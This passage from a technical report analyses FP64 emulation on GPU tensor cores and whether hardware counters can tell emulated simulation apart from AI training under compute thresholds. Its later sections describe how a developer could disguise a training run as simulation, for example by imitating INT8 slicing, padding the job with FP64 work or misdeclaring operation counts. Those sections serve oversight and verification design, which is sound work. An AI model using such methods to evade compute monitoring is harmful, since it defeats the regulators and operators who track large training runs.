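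Badly scaled matrices did cause errors. In another test, Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied each column of A by a random power of two between 2⁻ᵐ and 2ᵐ, and divided the matching row of B by the same number. This leaves the exact product unchanged, and native FP64 gave the same result as before. Scheme II lost accuracy even at modest m, and from about m = 34 the overall size of its result was clearly wrong. A simulation could have this problem if one matrix mixes quantities in very different units. Such matrices are often ill-conditioned too, which may be what Malaya had seen.

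The software in this test used a fixed number of moduli and lacked an equivalent of NVIDIA's check on exponents, which is designed to catch this problem. The result is a good reason not to use emulation without such a check, but it doesn't show that cuBLAS would fail. Neither company has published a broad comparison on complete simulations, and Świrydowicz and colleagues leave that for future work.

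Malaya also objected that emulation does not follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, in how it handles infinities, NaNs and the difference between positive and negative zero. Schwarz and colleagues confirm this. Their program catches infinities and NaNs in the input, but it treats negative zero as plain zero. It also produces fewer new infinities and NaNs than native FP64. If a running total briefly exceeds the largest FP64 number, native arithmetic returns an infinity, while emulation can return the correct finite value. That is usually an improvement, but a program that relies on the infinity as a warning would miss it. Ernst told The Register that most scientific users would not find this a serious problem, though it depends on the application.

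Reproducibility is a point in favour of emulation. Świrydowicz and colleagues ran the same matrix products on all three GPUs, and each version of scheme II gave bit-for-bit identical results on every GPU. The native FP64 results differed between chips, and the differences grew with the condition number. Reproducibility makes it easier to check one machine's calculations on another, though identical results are not necessarily more accurate.

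The objection about memory is better founded. Malaya said in January that emulation takes about twice as much memory as native FP64, and AMD's later measurements were higher. For matrices of size 40,960, the two inputs and the result occupy about 37.5 gigabytes. INT8 emulation needs another 64 to 83 gigabytes of temporary storage for the remainders, for a total of about three times the native amount. In the same measurements, FP8 emulation with 12 moduli takes about five times the native amount. The increase is therefore largest on chips such as the B300, where INT8 is too slow to be useful. Lockwood points out in *Ozaki scheme* that many simulations are already short of GPU memory.

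A program can reduce the temporary storage by calculating the result in blocks. Uchino and colleagues estimate that INT8 emulation with 14 moduli needs 27 gigabytes of temporary storage for matrices of size 16,384. By their formula, calculating one 4,096 × 4,096 block of the result at a time would need about 3 gigabytes, and emulation on a B200 still outperforms native FP64 at that block size. Successive products can also reuse the same space, so a simulation's total memory use triples only if a single matrix product accounts for nearly all of that use.

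AMD plans to support the Ozaki schemes in its own software despite these objections. Malaya told HPCwire that he saw no reason not to, and suggested libraries that switch between native and emulated FP64 as they run. His remaining objection is that fewer than 10% of scientific applications do the kind of matrix multiplication that these schemes can speed up.

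## Whether emulated simulation can be told apart from training

A simulation that emulates FP64 moves its largest matrix products onto the low-precision units that AI training uses. If the emulation uses INT8, an operator can probably still recognise an honest simulation, because large training runs seldom use INT8. If it uses FP8, the tensor readings may look like those of a training run, so the operator would need other evidence.

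### What the tensor counters would show

The main studies of emulation report speed, accuracy and memory use but no counter readings, so the patterns in this table are inferences from how the methods work. The patterns apply to the time a job spends multiplying large matrices.

| Job | General tensor field | Integer (IMMA) | 16-bit (HMMA) | FP64 tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation in native FP64 | high | near 0 | near 0 | high |
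| Simulation with INT8 emulation | high | high | near 0 | near 0 |
| Simulation with FP8 emulation | high | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Training in BF16 | high | near 0 | high | near 0 |
| Training mostly in FP8 | high | near 0 | low, but above 0 | near 0 |

Published speeds give a rough idea of how high the readings would be:

tensor activity ≈ FP64 speed × low-precision products per FP64 product ÷ peak low-precision rate

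For matrices of size 16,384, Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 trillion FP64 operations per second on a B200 using 16 INT8 products, which implies tensor activity of 0.47. They measured 64 trillion on a GB300 using 36 FP8 products, which implies 0.46. A language model in training could easily produce the same readings, so the level of activity does not distinguish emulated simulation from training. For matrices of size 1,024, tensor activity falls below 0.04 on both chips.

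The decision rule proposed earlier would label both emulated simulations "probably AI", because it counts all tensor work outside FP64 as low precision. Its extra check for integer work would correct the label for the INT8 simulation but not for the FP8 one.

The general tensor field appears to respond to FP8. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of AI efficiency based on tensor activity and clock speed, and tests it on matrix products in FP16, TF32 and FP8. Because the measure works at any precision, an emulated simulation would also score as an efficient AI job.

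A small amount of 16-bit work might still distinguish FP8 training from FP8 emulation. DeepSeek-V3's training used FP8 for most of its matrix products but not all, whereas FP8 emulation needs no 16-bit products. An HMMA reading clearly above zero would therefore point towards training, but only if the chip does not count FP8 instructions under HMMA. NVIDIA does not say whether it does.

NVIDIA's *GEMM-based Emulation in cuEST*, part of the documentation for its quantum chemistry library, describes DMMA as the tensor cores' double-precision matrix operation and DFMA as a scalar operation. The Kempner Institute is therefore probably wrong to label DMMA as TF32 and FP32. An operator who measures native FP64 matrix work should include DMMA. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists separate percentages for DMMA, DFMA, HMMA and IMMA.

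### Which chips favour INT8 or FP8

Users will mostly choose whichever format is faster on their chip:

| Chip | Likely format for emulation | Where it would show | Distinct from ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | INT8, since it has no FP8 units | general tensor field only | no |
| H200, B200 | INT8 | IMMA | yes |
| MI355X | INT8 | AMD's count of INT8 operations | yes |
| B300 | FP8 | general tensor field | probably not |
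| Rubin | FP8 or TI16 | unclear | unclear |

INT8 emulation needs fewer products than FP8 emulation, so it is faster wherever the two formats run at the same speed. They do on the B200 and, according to Mukunoki, on AMD's MI350 series, but not on the B300. Rubin is harder to predict because NVIDIA's software for it reportedly uses the integer format TI16. Emulation on Rubin would be easy to recognise if the chip counts TI16 work under IMMA, which an operator could check with a test program.

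The B300 is therefore the worst case, because it has so little native FP64 that users with large matrix products have a strong reason to emulate it, and the format they would use is also common in training.

High IMMA activity doesn't prove that a job is a simulation, even on a B200, because the job could be running a trained model. Mukunoki notes that INT8 works well for this, though it is poorly suited to training. A law that restricts only training would not cover such jobs, so mistaking them for simulations might do little harm.

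A developer could also deliberately train in INT8 by using emulation's slicing method. Two 8-bit slices hold about as many bits as a 16-bit number, and multiplying them takes three INT8 products with the usual shortcut. At the B200's peak rates, this would be 1.5 times slower than BF16 and three times slower than FP8. A 90-day BF16 run would take about 135 days, plus the time for slicing. On a B300, it would be 45 times slower than BF16. These figures are calculated from peak rates, not measured in a training run, but they suggest that a state could tolerate the slowdown from imitating INT8 emulation on a B200.

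### Signs outside the tensor cores

Emulation leaves other traces, but most are ambiguous or hard to observe:

| Sign | Does a counter show it? | Whom the observer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing and rebuilding | partly, as integer and memory activity | whoever controls the GPU readings |
| Leftover FP64 work | yes | whoever controls the GPU readings |
| Matrix shapes | no, this needs a profiler or a log of library calls | whoever controls the software |
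| Memory use | yes, but only the amount | whoever controls the GPU readings |
| Traffic between chips | yes, for links between GPUs | nobody at the site, if the verifier owns the network meter |
| Library records | no | whoever controls the software |

Before each matrix product, a program emulating FP64 has to convert every input into many small numbers. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) places this work on the GPU's integer pipe, which has its own DCGM field. High integer activity between bursts of tensor work would be consistent with emulation. Low-precision training also converts its inputs, but each becomes one number instead of a dozen or more. The difference could be large enough to measure, but it shrinks as matrices grow and multiplication takes up more of the time. Matsuoka also describes ways to move part of the conversion onto the tensor cores, which would weaken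 this sign.

Most simulations also contain FP64 steps that emulation does not speed up. Suppose each time step needs 1,000 trillion FP64 operations in large matrix products and 10 trillion in other steps. On a GB300, the emulated products take 15.6 seconds and the other steps take 7.7 seconds, so the FP64 pipe is busy for a third of the time. The low-precision share of busy time is about 48%, and under the decision rule the operator would ask the user. On a B200, the other steps take a quarter of a second and the low-precision share is about 94%, which looks like AI.

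The FP64 field is thus most useful on the chips where the tensor fields are least useful. However, simulation developers may also remove the remaining FP64 work. For irregular calculations, cuEST uses "float-float" arithmetic, which represents one number as the sum of two FP32 numbers. A chemistry job that does this could have high IMMA and FP32 activity and almost no FP64 activity. A dishonest developer could also add FP64 work to a training run to make it look like simulation, and very little would be enough on a B300.

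**Matrix shapes.** Emulation replaces one matrix product with many of exactly the same size, such as 28 in a row with seven slices. A layer in a language model usually needs three of similar size, and they do not all run together. The repetition would be good evidence, but DCGM samples too slowly to show it. An emulated product of size 4,096 takes about 4 milliseconds on a GB300 with FP8 emulation, while DCGM's shortest sampling interval is 100 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA. A profiler could record each kernel, but it may need the user's cooperation.

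**Memory use.** Emulation needs extra memory, but training fills memory as well, so a full GPU is weak evidence of either.

Emulation shouldn't change how much data the chips exchange unless a program sends the slices themselves, because the inputs and results of an emulated product are still FP64 numbers. An operator could therefore compare a suspected simulation's traffic with that of an earlier native run of the same code. DCGM reports traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, and a verifier could meter the cables between machines without relying on the GPU. But codes dominated by large matrix products often exchange large blocks of data, so their traffic may look more like training traffic than a weather model's does.

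The operator could save the environment variable that turns on emulation in cuBLAS with the job's other records. This would show only that the user allowed emulation, not that the library used it, and a user could also set the variable for a training run without any drawback. A record of every emulated matrix multiplication would be more informative, but it would come from software that the user or operator controls.

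The operator could also test a workload by rerunning a few time steps with the emulation setting off. A real emulated simulation should then shift work from the low-precision tensor cores to the FP64 units, while a BF16 or FP8 training run would hardly change. The test would have to be short, because large matrix products on a GB300 would run nearly 60 times slower without emulation. The operator would not need to read the user's code, but a user who expected the test could write a program that responds to the setting. Software such as cuEST, which has its own emulation options, might need a different switch.

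### How much simulation uses large matrix products

Estimates of how many simulations could benefit from emulation are low, but they measure different things. Matrix multiplication (GEMM) took about 3.5% of the time in the benchmark survey by Domke and colleagues, so emulating it could save at most that much. Malaya of AMD estimates that fewer than 10% of applications are suitable. On Perlmutter, tensor cores accounted for 23% of the arithmetic pipes' active time in July 2024, but some of that was probably AI.

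Current emulation methods could probably apply to between a few percent and a fifth of simulation time, depending on the machine. The share will be highest at centres with many chemistry and materials users. NVIDIA has built INT8 emulation into cuEST for this kind of work, so its users may not need to write emulation code themselves.

Even a simulation that uses emulation may not look much like training. In the same survey, the physics code Laghos spent 41% of its time in GEMM. If emulation made those matrix multiplications 3.6 times faster, as it does for large matrices on a B200, they would take 16% of the reduced running time, and average tensor activity would be about 0.08. Laghos might gain less if its matrices are small. But a larger speedup would make the simulation look less like training, because other steps would take up a larger share of the running time.

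Simulations that spend nearly all their time on very large matrix products are therefore the most likely to cause false alarms. Few codes do this, but they could matter to an operator who examines only the largest jobs.

### The proposal to use FP8 for nearly everything

These estimates would be far too low if emulation also worked for calculations limited by memory speed. Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, first published *FP8 is All You Need* in June 2026, and the paper was at revision 37 by September. He argues that FP8 matrix units could do most of the multiplication in the main kinds of simulation, including those that use grids and sparse matrices.

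The B300 has little FP64 capacity. A simple stencil, which updates each grid point from its neighbours, does about 0.5 operations per byte. The chip's memory is fast enough for 4 trillion of these operations per second, but its FP64 units can do only a third of that. Matsuoka calculates that FP8 emulation raises the chip's FP64 limit to about 135 trillion operations per second. The stencil could then run as fast as memory allows, provided the program converts the numbers into FP8 pieces on the chip and never writes those pieces to main memory.

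His model adds four costs: the extra FP8 products, any extra memory traffic, the conversion of inputs and the rebuilding of results. Earlier versions left out the conversion of inputs. Three NVIDIA researchers pointed this out in a technical review, and the correction changed some of the conclusions:

| Calculation | Matsuoka's current projection |
|---|---|
| Stencils and products with several vectors | faster than native FP64 on a B300, but by less than earlier versions projected |
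| Sparse matrix times one vector | native FP64 is better with current conversion software |
| Dense matrix times one vector | native FP64 is better with current conversion software |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | 1.3 to 1.9 times faster than native FP64 on a B300, but well below the memory limit |
| Long sums | FP32 with a correction for rounding errors |

The speeds are projections from the model, and Matsuoka plans to measure his open constants in a third part. For the Fourier transform of a 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 grid, he projects 63 to 87 milliseconds, compared with 12.9 milliseconds if memory were the only limit. He thinks changes to future chips could close most of that gap.

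Matsuoka's projected limit for Rubin rose from about 108 to 473 trillion operations per second when he replaced an outdated figure for the chip's FP8 speed. On a GB300, Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 64 trillion for dense matrices of size 16,384 and 74 trillion for size 32,768, about 47% and 55% of Matsuoka's limit for the B300. NVIDIA's advertised 200 trillion for Rubin is 42% of his limit for that chip. These figures support the claim that FP8 emulation works for dense matrices, but existing tests don't cover stencils or sparse solvers, which are also part of his argument.

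If the proposal works, many simulations that now leave the tensor cores idle would start to use them. A stencil running at 4 trillion FP64 operations per second would need about 150 trillion FP8 operations per second, or 3% of the B300's FP8 peak in Matsuoka's figures. Tensor cores process at least eight columns at a time, and a calculation that fills only one wastes the other seven, so tensor activity could be as high as 24%. Memory activity would stay close to its maximum, unlike in the large matrix products of training, so tensor and memory activity together might still identify the stencil, though nobody has measured this either.

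The effect on the FP64 field would be more serious. Matsuoka keeps native FP64 for inputs that the emulation cannot handle and for sparse calculations where conversion adds too much overhead. Better software could reduce these exceptions, and a low FP64 reading would then lose most of its value as evidence against simulation.

### Operation counts and legal thresholds

Emulation also inflates the number of operations a chip performs. Ignoring conversion and rebuilding, a simulation that needs 10²⁴ FP64 operations in matrix products would perform:

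| Method | Products for each FP64 product | Low-precision operations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme II, INT8, 14 moduli | 14 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Scheme I, INT8, 7 slices | 28 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Scheme II, FP8, 12 moduli | 36 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Scheme I, INT8, 15 slices | 120 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

A simulation of this size is realistic for a leading machine. At its HPL speed, El Capitan could do 10²⁴ FP64 operations in 6.4 days.

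All four totals exceed 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the last also exceeds the 10²⁶ of the rescinded US executive order. Neither rule would treat the simulation as a large AI model, though, because both thresholds apply to computation used to train one:

| | EU AI Act | US executive order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | more than 10²⁵ | more than 10²⁶ |
| Operations counted | floating-point | integer or floating-point |
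| What it applies to | training of general-purpose AI models | training of AI models |
| Effect | presumption of high-impact capabilities | duty to report, until January 2025 |

Whether INT8 training counts toward a compute threshold may depend on the threshold's wording. The US order explicitly included integer operations, but the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer might argue that INT8 multiplications do not count. That would be odd, because the rule uses computation to estimate a model's capabilities.

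The EU text also leaves open how to treat different precisions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters, and counting them equally whether they are in FP32, FP16 or FP8. Under these recommendations, which do not represent the Commission's position, none of an emulated simulation's operations would count.

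An operator who uses counters to find undeclared training runs can mistake emulated simulation for training. One of the two methods that Erben and colleagues recommend for measuring training multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation. Applied to an unidentified job, this method cannot distinguish 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations of emulation from the same amount of training. The operator would flag a simulation that would have been far below either threshold in native FP64.

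Dividing the total by 28 would correct the figure for an honest user with seven slices. But the number of slices can change with the data, because matrices with a wide range of values need more slices. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to measure how this range affects emulation speed in cuBLAS. A user who knows the matrix sizes and the number of slices should be able to predict the operation count, and the operator could compare that prediction with the counters.

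Users could abuse an automatic discount by lying. Someone who trained a model with 10²⁶ INT8 operations could claim the job was a simulation using seven-slice emulation and declare only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FP64 operations. The operator should therefore allow the discount only after confirming that the job uses emulation, for example by rerunning part of it with emulation off.

An outside verifier can rule out training by showing that a machine's total low-precision work was too small, but emulation weakens this method because it adds to that total. If 10,000 B200s spent a tenth of a year on emulated matrix products with tensor activity of 0.47, they would perform about 6.7 × 10²⁵ INT8 operations. If hidden training needed three INT8 products in place of each BF16 product, the same activity could conceal a run equivalent to 2.2 × 10²⁵ BF16 operations, more than twice the EU threshold. The verifier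 could no longer rule out training from the totals alone and would need evidence about the jobs themselves.
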